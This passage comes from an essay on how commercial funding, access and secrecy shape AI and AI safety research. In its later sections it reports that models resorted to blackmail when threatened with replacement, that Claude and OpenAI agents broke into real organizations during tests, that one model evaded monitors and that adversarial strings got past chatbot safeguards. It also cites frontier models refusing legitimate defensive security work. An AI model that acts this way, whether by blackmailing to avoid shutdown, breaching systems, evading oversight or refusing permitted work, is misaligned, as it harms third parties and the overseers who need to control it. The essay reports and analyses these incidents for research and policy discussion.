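In 2025 the frontier laboratories began making agreements with whole universities. That March, OpenAI announced NextGenAI, a consortium of fifteen institutions including Harvard, MIT and Oxford, and promised $50 million in research grants, computing funds and access to its models. An equal split would give each institution a little over $3 million, a tiny part of what these universities spend on research and a far smaller share than the 12% that changed behaviour in Australia.

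The money in these agreements, however, is a poor measure of the influence they might bring OpenAI. A researcher who wants to study how OpenAI's newest models behave can get access only from OpenAI, but if she loses a grant of the same value, she can apply to another funder. Resource dependence theory therefore predicts that access would bring OpenAI more influence than cash, especially over people who study its models, including safety researchers.

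In other agreements the university is the customer. California State University arranged in early 2025 to buy ChatGPT for more than 460,000 students, and Anthropic began supplying Claude to Northeastern University and the London School of Economics that spring. The university can in principle change suppliers, which gives it some power, but switching becomes harder once teachers have built courses around one company's product. An administrator who has just signed a large contract may also not welcome a professor's report that the product is unsafe. Slaughter and Rhoades devoted part of their book to similar deals, in which universities give outside companies access to their students.

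### Research that starts from a company's model

Academics can depend on companies without receiving anything from them directly. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, tried to measure this in natural language processing. (Mohamed Abdalla also worked on *The Grey Hoodie Project*.) The team chose a hundred papers at random from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference in the field. For each paper, they recorded the trained models and datasets used, the earlier results the researchers were trying to beat, and who had produced them.

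Eighty-seven of the hundred papers used at least one pre-trained model, and companies had made nearly all of these models. Companies also helped produce most of the cited models, datasets and results to beat that dated from 2022. Yet only 13.3% of that year's papers in the field's main archive had an author from industry. Aitken and colleagues concluded that researchers relied on industry's work at least three times as much as expected from its share of papers.

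The ratio looks larger because the comparison is with the whole archive, which includes many smaller venues. In the EMNLP sample itself, 44% of papers had an industry author. A majority of citations is still high compared with 44%, but nowhere near three times the expected level. Aitken and colleagues also classified a paper as industry work if even one author worked for a company, so a university project with one Google co-author counted as industry work. (Classifying papers by the majority of their authors instead made only a small difference to their main results.) The more important finding, that 87 papers used an existing model, does not depend on either choice.

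Aitken and colleagues say that reliance is not proof of "corporate capture", in which companies use their influence to affect the direction and findings of research. A biologist can rely on a microscope without being captured by its manufacturer. Reliance becomes a concern when the supplier can take the tool away or stop people from looking inside it. Language researchers could download and keep many of the models they used in 2022. But when a company retires a model it offered only as a service, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiments done on it.

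Academics also responded to their lack of resources by choosing different work. In the EMNLP sample, eleven papers written wholly by academics analysed or interpreted existing methods, compared with five with industry authors. Analysis takes less computing power than building models, and it is close to what safety research needs. Reliance on companies' models may therefore push some academics towards work that is useful for safety.

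### One university safety group

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, shows how these influences combine. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded it in 2016 to study how machines could serve human preferences while remaining uncertain about what those preferences are. Its largest early supporter was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy announced grants to CHAI of about $5.6 million in 2016 and about $11.4 million in 2021, each over five years.

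This is market-like behaviour in Slaughter and Leslie's sense, though no company is buying anything. The donor could influence the centre most when deciding whether to renew a grant. It does not need to ask for a particular result, because it can fund people who already share its view of AI risk. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so philanthropic money in this field can come from someone with a stake in a frontier laboratory.

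The companies' influence on CHAI comes mainly through jobs. Anca Dragan, one of its Berkeley professors, joined Google DeepMind in 2024 to lead work on safety and alignment, and Rohin Shah, who did his doctorate at the centre, had already joined. These moves may well have made DeepMind's models safer. But even if nobody at the companies intends it, doctoral students who hope to follow them have a reason to choose problems that AI companies care about, and perhaps to be polite about the companies' products.

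OpenAI and Anthropic also give outside researchers credits to use their models for free, and a university group that accepts them is relying on a company it may want to criticize. A group that tests frontier models for deception needs a company's help, but much of CHAI's early research did not, because it was mathematical or used small simulations.

Russell's main protection is his tenure at Berkeley. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that called on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. His signature shows that a tenured professor with several sources of money could oppose the companies in public. It doesn't prove that he was independent of every donor, because the Future of Life Institute, which organized the letter, had helped to fund CHAI at the start. Russell's students and junior staff, who live on grants and need their next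 job, are in a weaker position.

### Do critics of the market exaggerate it?

The sociologists David Frank and John Meyer argue that scholars of higher education pay too much attention to competition, and that they study the organizations they work in but miss the success of the university as a worldwide institution. Brendan Cantwell, who has written about academic capitalism with Slaughter, responds in *Does Citizenship Matter in the Republic of Science?*, a collection of short essays by Antonowicz, Cantwell and colleagues. He grants that the field tends to be pessimistic and may sometimes dwell too much on local conflicts. But he argues that the global university now faces a crisis of governance, and that such crises begin in local conflicts over who pays for research and who controls it.

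Both sides are partly right about AI. Universities still produce most of the publications, as Frank and Meyer would expect, but the pay gap and the falling success rate for federal grants are well documented evidence of competition. Scholars exaggerate when they write as if competition had turned universities into firms. Jessop (2017), in *Varieties of academic capitalism and entrepreneurial universities*, sets out the steps by which an activity becomes fully capitalist, from simple exchange to production for profit and then control by finance. He concludes that higher education has not completed them and probably won't. A firm can judge itself by its profits, while a university has several vague and sometimes conflicting goals, and only full privatization would make profit override the others.

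Another objection, that public and non-profit bodies still pay for most AI research, is probably right about universities but wrong if it includes research inside companies. In the National Science Foundation's survey for the 2023 fiscal year, which covers all subjects, the federal government funded about 55% of research spending at American universities and businesses funded about 6%. Aitken and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2021 Google spent more on DeepMind alone than the US government spent on all non-military AI research.

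Academic capitalism can partly answer the objection for universities as well. Slaughter and Leslie claimed only that a modest amount of outside money could change behaviour when other funds were shrinking, not that companies paid for most research. Funding surveys also miss much of what companies supply, such as free credits, downloadable models and the prospect of a job. The theory cannot establish whether researchers who depend on companies reach worse conclusions, and it may be too broad, since almost anything a university does to raise money counts as evidence for it. It does make one testable prediction. If dependence gives companies influence, then academics with secure public funding and their own computers should be more willing to criticize frontier laboratories than equally able colleagues who have neither.

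## The case that commercial research can be good science

Ziman, like Slaughter and Leslie, compared commercial science with an academic science that he thought was freer of outside interests. Defenders of commercial research reply that this comparison makes universities look better than they are. They also argue that institutions that mix scholarship with business can produce reliable knowledge, and that company researchers are better placed than anyone else to find some kinds of fault in AI models.

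### Scientists with a stake in the answer

The Apollo missions were a rare chance to watch scientists waiting for evidence that might prove them wrong. In *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research*, Mitroff describes interviews with more than forty scientists who took part. He spoke to each of them four times over three years, usually between missions. He wanted to know whether some had committed to a theory about the Moon before Apollo 11, and whether they would cling to it when the new data contradicted it.

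The scientists readily named a few colleagues who would. Nearly all the scientists laughed at the idea of the dispassionate, unbiased observer, and many thought scientists ought to take sides. One said that somebody has to argue for each side of the evidence, or part of the case will never be heard. Another said that without commitment nobody would have the energy to fight the physical and bureaucratic obstacles to collecting data on the Moon. They objected to cheating, though one admitted that scientists subconsciously give less weight to data that contradicts their views. Mitroff granted that many of these reasons might be rationalizations, but he thought they still revealed the rules scientists worked by.

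Mitroff developed the point in *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), where he paired the accepted norms of science with opposites that scientists also defend. The course notes *Scientific norms and counter-norms* (2023) reproduce his list. The opposite of openness is protective control over one's discoveries, which makes secrecy "a necessary moral act". The opposite of organized skepticism is believing one's own findings with utter conviction and doubting everyone else's. Mitroff thought that science needs both Merton's norms and their opposites, because each set keeps the other in check.

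If this is right, a company with a stake in its results is in much the same position as a professor with a pet theory. But the lunar scientists had protections that AI research often lacks. NASA distributed Moon rock to many laboratories, so a rival could test a theory on the same material. Scientists who kept a discovery secret to be first also had to publish it eventually to get the credit, whereas a company can profit from a discovery without ever publishing it. The Apollo study is good evidence that biased people can do sound science together, but it gives little support to one company's claims about a model that only its staff can inspect.

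### Freedom in company laboratories

The historian Steven Shapin defended industrial science in *The Scientific Life* (2008). Academics had long assumed that scientists who joined companies would spend their days taking orders and avoiding accountants, but Shapin found little historical support for this. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Eastman Kodak, Dow Chemical and American Cyanamid gave senior scientists free time to pursue their own interests. Kenneth Mees, who directed research at Kodak for four decades, liked to advise against planning research.

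Mees had a commercial reason for this. Nobody can tell in advance which research will be profitable, and executives learned that strict accounting would stifle the work they were betting on. University scientists, meanwhile, were coming to depend on outside grants. When only a small share of proposals is funded, the safest way to win a grant is to propose something with few visible flaws. A chemist at Kodak in 1950 may well have had more freedom to follow a hunch than a young professor with a grant to renew.

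The literary scholar Barbara Herrnstein Smith (2009), in *It's like getting married*, objects that Shapin lets the views of laboratory managers overrule those of academic critics, as though managers simply reported the facts. Her complaint is fair, because Mees is not a neutral witness to how well he ran his own laboratory. The New York reviewer adds that Shapin's account of industrial laboratories mostly stops around the middle of the twentieth century. The most famous of these laboratories, Bell Labs, belonged to a telephone monopoly that could wait for results, whereas frontier laboratories are racing one another.

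Smith also mentions Alvin Weinberg, whose case is closer to safety research. Weinberg directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American government centre for nuclear research, and later lost his job for voicing worries about reactor safety. Oak Ridge was not a business, so commerce alone can't explain his dismissal. But his case shows that the freedom to choose research questions, which Kodak's scientists often had, is different from the freedom to give unwelcome answers, which Weinberg needed. Shapin's defenders tend to conflate the two. Safety researchers need the second more, and free research time at a film company is poor evidence that they have it.

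### Knowledge from mixed institutions

Other defenders of commercial research accept that universities and companies differ, and argue that science gains when they mix. In *The New Production of Knowledge* (1994), Michael Gibbons and five colleagues contrasted two ways of doing research. In "Mode 1", the specialists in a discipline set the problems and judge the answers. In "Mode 2", people from several disciplines and kinds of organization work together on a practical problem and often disband when they have dealt with it. Other specialists still check the work, but so do the people who have to use it, and the criteria include whether it is affordable and socially acceptable.

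Gibbons and his colleagues saw this as a wider form of quality control, because a finding that has to work for engineers, doctors and regulators faces tests that no journal referee would set. Some AI safety research seems to need this mix of people. Finding out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes biologists, machine-learning engineers and officials who know what is secret, and a university department rarely has all of them. But a result can satisfy everyone involved and still be wrong, especially if they all want the product to go ahead.

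Mode 2 was also partly a recommendation presented as a description. Reviewing the literature in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) notes that later researchers found the older mode had clearly survived. Outside partners had become more important, but academics had worked hard to keep control of their own standards.

Universities have a more secure place in the "triple helix", a model that Henry Etzkowitz and Loet Leydesdorff developed in the 1990s. In this model, universities, industry and government each keep their main task but take on some of the others' work, so universities found companies, companies train researchers and publish papers, and governments invest in new firms. Etzkowitz expected a university with many kinds of backer to become more independent, because it would rely less on any one.

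Resource dependence theory leads to the same expectation wherever there are many suppliers, though this sounds like the opposite of what Slaughter and Leslie feared. A biology department can seek money from dozens of drug companies, charities and public bodies, but someone who studies frontier models has only a handful of companies to ask.

The sociologists Daniel Kleinman and Steven Vallas took a middle view, which they called "asymmetrical convergence". Their studies of the life sciences drew on interviews with researchers and support staff in universities and biotechnology. They found that universities were adopting the outlook of companies, while companies that wanted good scientists were adopting some of the customs of universities, but that industry gained more from the exchange. Inside each institution, a small group of sought-after scientists gained autonomy while temporary teachers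 and other staff became worse off.

On this view, a company can sincerely adopt academic norms, though they may not extend to everyone who does its research. A well-known safety researcher whom every laboratory wants to hire can insist on publishing, but a contractor who tests models for a few months probably can't.

Houssard looked for convergence in AI by studying about nine thousand papers with released code. Purely academic papers were still the most common, and academics and company researchers worked quite differently. Mixed teams resembled company researchers in their questions and practices, and their papers and code did better than those of academics. This fits asymmetrical convergence happening through joint projects. But companies may choose to join projects that already resemble their own, in which case the academics in mixed teams had less to change.

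### What a company adds to a researcher's work

The most practical argument for commercial research is that frontier laboratories have both the means and the motive to find faults in their models. They have access and computing power that outsiders lack, and they have customers to lose. A bank will not let a model handle its email if the model might blackmail the staff, so the developer has good reason to find that fault before the bank does. This motive is strong for faults that quickly hurt paying customers, but much weaker for harm that falls on strangers or takes years to appear.

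Whether company resources lead to better science is hard to measure, because companies hire people who were already doing well. Papers from top AI conferences with a company's involvement averaged 115 citations within five years, against 38 for other papers, but much of that gap may reflect who wrote them. Yue (2023), in *I, Google*, partly avoided this problem by comparing papers that the same person published in the same year with different teams. He studied 3,965 researchers who had university and company affiliations at the same time. In 2018, for example, Joelle Pineau of McGill University and Facebook published with industry colleagues on how hard it is to reproduce results in one branch of AI, and with university colleagues on a smart wheelchair and on cancer treatment in mice.

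Comparing a researcher only with herself in the same year removes differences in talent, reputation and general interests. Yue also controlled for the university involved and for the size and experience of the team, and adjusted citations for the field. With these controls, a paper with full company involvement still had between 12% and 44% more citations than one with none, depending on the statistical method. The advantage was greatest among the most cited papers, with full company involvement making a paper about 54% more likely to be in the top 5%. The advantage was also larger at companies that published more research, which Yue used as a rough measure of their resources.

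He explains the result as a trade between resources and constraints. In his model a researcher has several ideas, each with a scientific value and a commercial value. At a university she picks the idea with the highest scientific value. At a company she picks the one with the highest commercial value, but the company's resources then multiply the scientific quality of the paper by some factor, *R*. Let *m* be the average scientific value of an idea, *M* the expected value of the best one, and *ρ* the correlation between scientific and commercial value. The idea she picks at the company is worth *m* + *ρ*(*M* − *m*) on average, so the company produces better science when

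*R* × [*m* + *ρ*(*M* − *m*)] > *M*.

Suppose an average idea has a scientific value of 10 and the best has 20. The university pursues the best idea, and the company pursues the one with the most commercial value. If commercial value is unrelated to scientific value (*ρ* = 0), the company's choice is worth 10 on average, so its resources must more than double the quality of the work to beat the university. If the correlation is 0.5, its choice is worth 15 on average, and its resources must improve the work by just over a third. If the correlation is −0.5, its choice is worth 5 on average, and its resources must more than quadruple the quality.

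The model is crude but useful for thinking about safety research, where the outcome depends on *ρ*. A method that stops an AI model from inventing facts is valuable to both science and sales. A demonstration that nobody should sell the AI model might be even more valuable to the public, but it would hurt the seller. We should therefore expect commercial research to be excellent on the first kind of problem and scarce on the second. Yue's data show signs of such steering, since company involvement made these researchers' papers about half as likely to be in medicine and 74% less likely to be in biochemistry.

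Yue writes in his abstract that company involvement "leads to" more citations, but in the body of the paper he more carefully calls the result a conditional correlation. Researchers may take their most promising ideas to the company because it has better equipment. Companies may also block some papers. Yue doubts that blocking explains the citation advantage, because a company would suppress a paper for commercial reasons and not because the science was poor. That is a reasonable defence of his estimate, but such suppression is still a concern for safety research, where the commercially awkward papers are often the ones that matter.

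Citations also measure attention, which is only loosely related to truth. People cite a paper because they use its software or because they read it when they saw it came from Google, and a high count doesn't show that anyone has reproduced the result. All the papers with citation data in this study appeared before 2018, when companies had no large language models to sell and had less to lose by publishing.

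Industry does less well on some other measures. Chow and Poon examined almost 400,000 AI papers from 2010 to 2021 in *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, a student project at the University of Hong Kong. After adjustment, industry papers had a 19.3% chance of being in the most cited tenth for their year, compared with 9.4% for academic papers. But academic papers did better on an index of "disruption", which is high when later papers cite a work but not the sources it built on. They had a 10.3% chance of reaching the top tenth, compared with 7.8% for industry papers. The index is no better a guide to truth than citations are, but the results suggest that the best-known papers are often not the ones that change a field's direction.

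Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025) found in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* that researchers who moved from universities to companies tended to produce less novel and less influential work afterwards. This doesn't necessarily contradict Yue, because the researchers Yue studied all kept a university post. Perhaps scientists benefit most from a company's resources when they can still take some ideas elsewhere.

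### Bad news from Anthropic

None of these studies looked at whether companies publish safety findings that embarrass them. Anthropic has published such findings at least twice, in quite different circumstances.

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues that used the blackmail scenario described earlier. They placed sixteen models from Anthropic and other developers in simulated companies and gave each a harmless business goal. They then threatened to replace the model or had the company adopt plans that conflicted with its goal. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Telling the models not to behave this way made it less common but did not stop it.

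Lynch and his colleagues admitted that they had contrived the scenarios to leave few other options, and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. They also released their code, so anyone who paid for access could run the same tests on many of the same models. This made the study open to organized skepticism even though most of the weights were secret. The results were embarrassing for Anthropic, whose best model tied for the highest rate, but its competitors' models did badly too, so a customer put off by the results had no obvious reason to switch.

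On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model had broken into three real organizations during tests, dating back to April, that the company had configured wrongly. Anadolu Agency reported the disclosure in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mythos 5 had also put a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and the package had run on fifteen systems. This time there were real victims, and Anthropic was admitting its own mistake as well as its models' behaviour.

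The blackmail study was an experiment that others could repeat, whereas the disclosure described past events, and outsiders mostly have to take Anthropic's word for what its logs contain. But both publications count against the idea that a company will publish only what helps it.

### What stays in the drawer

A critic can accept both examples and still ask how many others never came out. The two embarrassing publications could be everything Anthropic found or a small fraction of it, and outsiders couldn't tell which. Companies do hold work back. Quartz's *The dangers of letting Google lead AI research* points out, for instance, that Google has had the power to veto unflattering papers by its own researchers. The July disclosure involved organizations that might have discovered the breaches themselves, which gave Anthropic a reason to speak first. That reason is absent when a worrying result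 comes from an internal experiment, because there is no victim who might tell a journalist.

Defenders of commercial research can partly answer the concern that companies withhold results. If a company runs the same tests on every model and publishes the list in advance, readers can see when a result is missing. Exploratory research has no such list, so researchers can leave out a finding without readers noticing. Routine testing can therefore earn more trust, although exploratory research is more likely to turn up surprises.

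Defenders can also say that the objection about unpublished work is narrower than it seems. Someone who reads that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs can repeat the test, and whether the result holds up doesn't depend on what else Anthropic has left unpublished. Unpublished work matters when a company, or a politician on its behalf, concludes that a model is safe, because that conclusion depends on there being no bad results, and only the company knows whether there are any.

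### Whether alarming results sell models

A different suspicion is that frightening results are advertising. A model that can plan blackmail or break into a company must be very capable, and some customers want capable models. Alarm may especially help Anthropic, because Anthropic presents itself as the careful company and has asked for regulation of its industry.

This suspicion explains some disclosures better than others. A laboratory that reports only that its model is a brilliant hacker is boasting, whatever its tone. But a laboratory that reports configuring its tests wrongly makes itself look careless, and one that reports a model's high rate of blackmail is unlikely to attract businesses looking for software to run their email. One way to judge a disclosure is to look for details that an advertiser would have left out.

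Merton's disinterestedness does not depend on motive. If Anthropic published the blackmail study partly to look responsible, the figures are no less accurate, and other researchers can check them. The desire for attention is more likely to distort the choice of subject than the results. A laboratory that gains from alarm will be drawn to dramatic behaviour in clever models, and may neglect duller failings, such as a model that gives slightly worse medical advice to people who write poor English. Readers could then misjudge which dangers are common, even if the account of each one is true.

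As a rule of thumb, courts give more weight to a statement that harms the person who makes it. By the same reasoning, a frontier laboratory is credible when it reports faults in its own models, and more credible when it also releases the means to check them. It is much less credible when it reports that it looked for faults and found none.

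## The case for secrecy in dangerous research

Even some people with nothing to sell think scientists should withhold certain results, because publishing them would help someone do great harm. On this view, openness is the wrong norm for part of AI research, even if universities did all of it. Merton called secrecy the antithesis of openness, and critics of commercial science usually take a withheld result as a sign of commercial interference.

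### Fission in 1939 and 1940

Physicists argued about secrecy in early 1939, months before the Second World War. Chemists in Berlin had just found the first evidence that uranium nuclei could split, and Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, began to worry that this could lead to a bomb. If each split released spare neutrons, these could split more nuclei and set off an explosive chain reaction. He asked colleagues in America, Britain and France to stop publishing on the subject so that Germany would not learn from them.

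Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same problem at Columbia University, disliked the idea but agreed to delay publication. Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused. In March and April his team published evidence that fission releases neutrons, and an estimate of how many. The Americans then published too. That spring German physicists wrote to two government departments about the possible uses of fission.

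Secrecy worked better in 1940. The Columbia group found that pure graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be suitable for a reactor, and did not publish the finding. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite that was not pure enough and reached the opposite conclusion, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, but a published American figure would have given Bothe a reason to check his own.

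That June, however, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published their discovery of neptunium, which pointed the way to plutonium, and British physicists protested. A committee led by the physicist Gregory Breit then arranged for American journals to send it papers on fission, and authors agreed to hold back the dangerous ones. Journals printed several of these after the war with their original dates of submission, so the authors still got credit for being first.

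In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed from their silence that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin.

Commercial interest doesn't explain who wanted secrecy. Joliot-Curie's team published its results and also applied for patents on nuclear energy. Szilard had patented the chain reaction years earlier and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

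### True information that does harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) named this kind of danger in *Information Hazards*. An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The danger can lie in details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or in a general idea. Bostrom's example of a dangerous idea is the fission bomb, because a capable team that knows a bomb is possible may be able to work out the rest. Drawing attention to a known danger can also help an attacker choose which of many possible weapons to pursue. Clumsy concealment can do the same, as it did with Flyorov. An AI laboratory therefore can't always make a paper safe by leaving out the code.

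Bostrom also distinguished two hazards that a company might be tempted to confuse. An enemy hazard is the risk that information will strengthen someone who threatens us. An intellectual property hazard is the risk that a firm will lose its advantage because a rival learns what it knows. A training method that makes a model good at designing viruses would pose both, since it would be useful to a terrorist and to a competitor. The company would want to keep it from competitors even if there were no terrorists.

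Bostrom thought that the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it did not exist, because ignorance has dangers too. He also warned that norms of truthful reporting are fragile, and that people who excuse one convenient breach may find it harder to object to the next.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) tried to work out when publishing a result makes misuse more or less likely.

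Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. It gives little to those who could have made the discovery themselves or learned it from other attackers, or to those who can't understand the paper or would need a lot of money and further knowledge to use it. Who benefits depends on what a laboratory releases. A scientific insight helps experts, code helps the less skilled, and trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

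Researchers often justify publishing dangerous findings by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because everyone in a field can use it at once. In 1939, for example, the French and American physicists could each have said this about the other group. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should consider what decision they would want the whole field to make.

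Publication helps defenders if it warns them of a danger they didn't know about or sets more people to work on a remedy. But there has to be a remedy, and people have to be able to install it. Software often meets both conditions, because programmers can often repair a flaw within weeks and send the repair out over the internet. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete cure was to replace the whole system. Publication helps defenders even less with nuclear weapons, since the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

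Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI was often harder to defend against than software flaws, because it can exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. No software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice, and a system for detecting fake voices might have to monitor everyone's calls. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases.

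They weighed only security and left out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, which could outweigh the harm. Much AI safety research also offers attackers very little. Anthropic's figures on how often models resort to blackmail, for example, are more useful to a company choosing a model than to an attacker. The harder cases are studies of how to get around a model's safeguards, or of how well it can help someone make a biological weapon.

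### The staged release of GPT-2

Shevlane and Dafoe were writing just after a quarrel over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI published only a small version at first, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, an approach it called a "staged release". Before releasing the full model, it let four outside research groups study it, and one found that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda.

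Other researchers didn't wait. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious person could easily do the same. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, because they thought defenders needed to study such a model. At first researchers had to email the team for the larger versions, but some months later anyone could download them. Grover was useful for detecting its own articles, but when the team filtered out the ones its detector caught, the remaining articles were harder to spot.

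In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This could mean either that the danger was never serious or that the delay gave people time to prepare. The Brown students' success is more informative because it showed that a laboratory can't protect the public for long by withholding something that two students can reproduce.

OpenAI never fully released its next model, GPT-3. From 2020 it sold access to the model and kept the weights private. By then it had set up a for-profit arm and agreed to a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft. OpenAI said that selling access made misuse easier to control and would help pay for its research. Both reasons may have been sincere, but the withholding no longer had an end date, and it would have made commercial sense even if GPT-3 had been harmless.

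### Secrecy and the freedom to pause

Another argument for secrecy concerns competition between developers rather than misuse. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short run. But as developers approached AI that could outperform people at most things, he argued, sharing code and scientific ideas would narrow the gap between competitors. Suppose that making such a system safe takes six months after the rest of it is ready. A developer with a two-year lead can take that time, but one whose rivals have the same algorithms may lose the race to somebody less careful. Bostrom therefore favoured partial openness, with developers sharing their safety methods and goals so that outsiders could contribute to the safety work and supervise the plans.

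This argument is awkward because it makes ordinary trade secrecy look like a public service, since anything that keeps the leader ahead also protects its freedom to pause. But that freedom benefits the public only if the leader uses it. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. That is some evidence that a leading company will stop, though the pause was much shorter than six months.

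Bostrom acknowledged that secrecy also has a political drawback, since openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) noted that many people feared this concentration of power, and that AI safety researchers disagreed about how open the field should be.

### Coordinated disclosure

Computer security has a working compromise between publishing immediately and never publishing, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, gives the maker time to repair it, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, normally allows ninety days. The company has the most to gain from silence and may prefer to ignore a private warning, so the deadline keeps it from controlling how long the flaw stays secret.

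Telling companies about a flaw before publishing it suits some AI safety research. In 2023 Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues found strings of apparently meaningless text that made chatbots ignore their safeguards, and they warned the chatbots' makers first. The companies could block particular strings, but Zou's team doubted that the weakness could ever be fully repaired.

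Shevlane and Dafoe warn that a delay helps only if somebody can use the time to fix something. One of the Brown students made a similar complaint about GPT-2, pointing out that security researchers often wait about a month, while OpenAI was waiting several. OpenAI used the language of disclosure, but there was no software maker who could issue a repair.

### Security secrets and trade secrets

The obvious objection is that safety is a convenient cover for trade secrets. Bostrom himself warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that many insiders get their power mainly from access to secrets, and so naturally see publication as a threat to national security.

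As with disinterestedness, it is more useful to examine a company's arrangements for secrecy than to ask whether it is sincere, since the same result can be both dangerous and valuable.

One test of a laboratory's secrecy is whether it withholds only the hazardous details or the whole finding. A company worried about biological weapons can publish how it tested a model and how often the model gave dangerous help, while leaving out the dangerous answers. If it also withholds the rate, its reason is probably not to keep information from terrorists. The test is less useful when the finding is itself the hazard, as with graphite in 1940.

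Dangerous research can be withheld from the public and still be shown to cleared outsiders. Breit's committee read the fission papers, and four research groups studied the full GPT-2. A company has good reason not to show its methods to a competitor, but that reason doesn't apply to a government institute that can keep secrets.

*Does the restriction expire?* Publication usually becomes less dangerous as attackers catch up or defenders prepare, so a security restriction should end on a set date or under a condition that outsiders can check. A company, by contrast, will want to keep a trade secret for as long as it is worth money.

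Bostrom considered, without settling on it, one response to information hazards: letting less prejudiced outsiders help decide which knowledge to promote or restrict, because scholars are likely to favour their own fields. Such outsiders are needed even more when a company stands to profit from its own decision, unlike Breit's committee, which had no product to sell.

### Restricted access to GPT-6 Astra

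OpenAI's policy on its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is a good test of these questions. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, OpenAI said that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk under its own Preparedness Framework. The company would release Astra but at first limit its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the organizations. OpenAI would then widen access through Daybreak, its programme for approved defenders.

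The restriction is narrow. OpenAI began releasing the rest of the model two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) includes some unwelcome findings, such as that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to try. OpenAI also said that it was telling software maintainers about two flaws Astra had found in their software during a test. This division fits Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, because telling maintainers about a particular flaw helps them patch it, but nobody can patch a general ability to find flaws. The cyber risk doesn't explain why OpenAI has not published Astra's weights, since it also keeps the weights of its commercial flagships secret.

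Some outsiders get access to the restricted functions through Daybreak. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* describes the controls on Daybreak's members, which include identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations. But OpenAI chooses the members and gives them access for security work. An evaluator checking OpenAI's claims about its models needs access on different terms.

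OpenAI set no end date. It said it would expand access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration", a condition that outsiders can't check. It nevertheless widened access on November 5, when it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, to selected customers in Daybreak's more specialized tier. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reported that all approved customers in that tier would get it over the following weeks, and that there had been little independent verification of OpenAI's results.

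OpenAI's restriction can also be useful only for a limited time. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable on cyber tasks to a closed model released five months earlier. The institute cautioned that open models might not match the latest advances as quickly. If they do, the restriction gives defenders a few months to prepare, and after that it would protect OpenAI's business more than the public.

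Some defenders think that restrictions of this kind already do more harm than good. Forlini reports that Anthropic's models refused to help Hugging Face respond to the attack by OpenAI's agents, so the company had to use an open Chinese model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) found that many defenders faced high refusal rates from frontier models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports security researchers' complaint that the limits on Daybreak's ordinary tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can take an open-weight model and remove its guardrails. A restriction that binds defenders but not attackers helps the wrong side. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support, which may help defenders who can't afford the service but doesn't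 help researchers OpenAI has not approved.

OpenAI also makes the decision alone, under rules it wrote, about a product it sells. Forlini reports that the company regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. It therefore has a reason to admit more customers, perhaps too soon, and a reason to keep the best functions inside a programme it controls.

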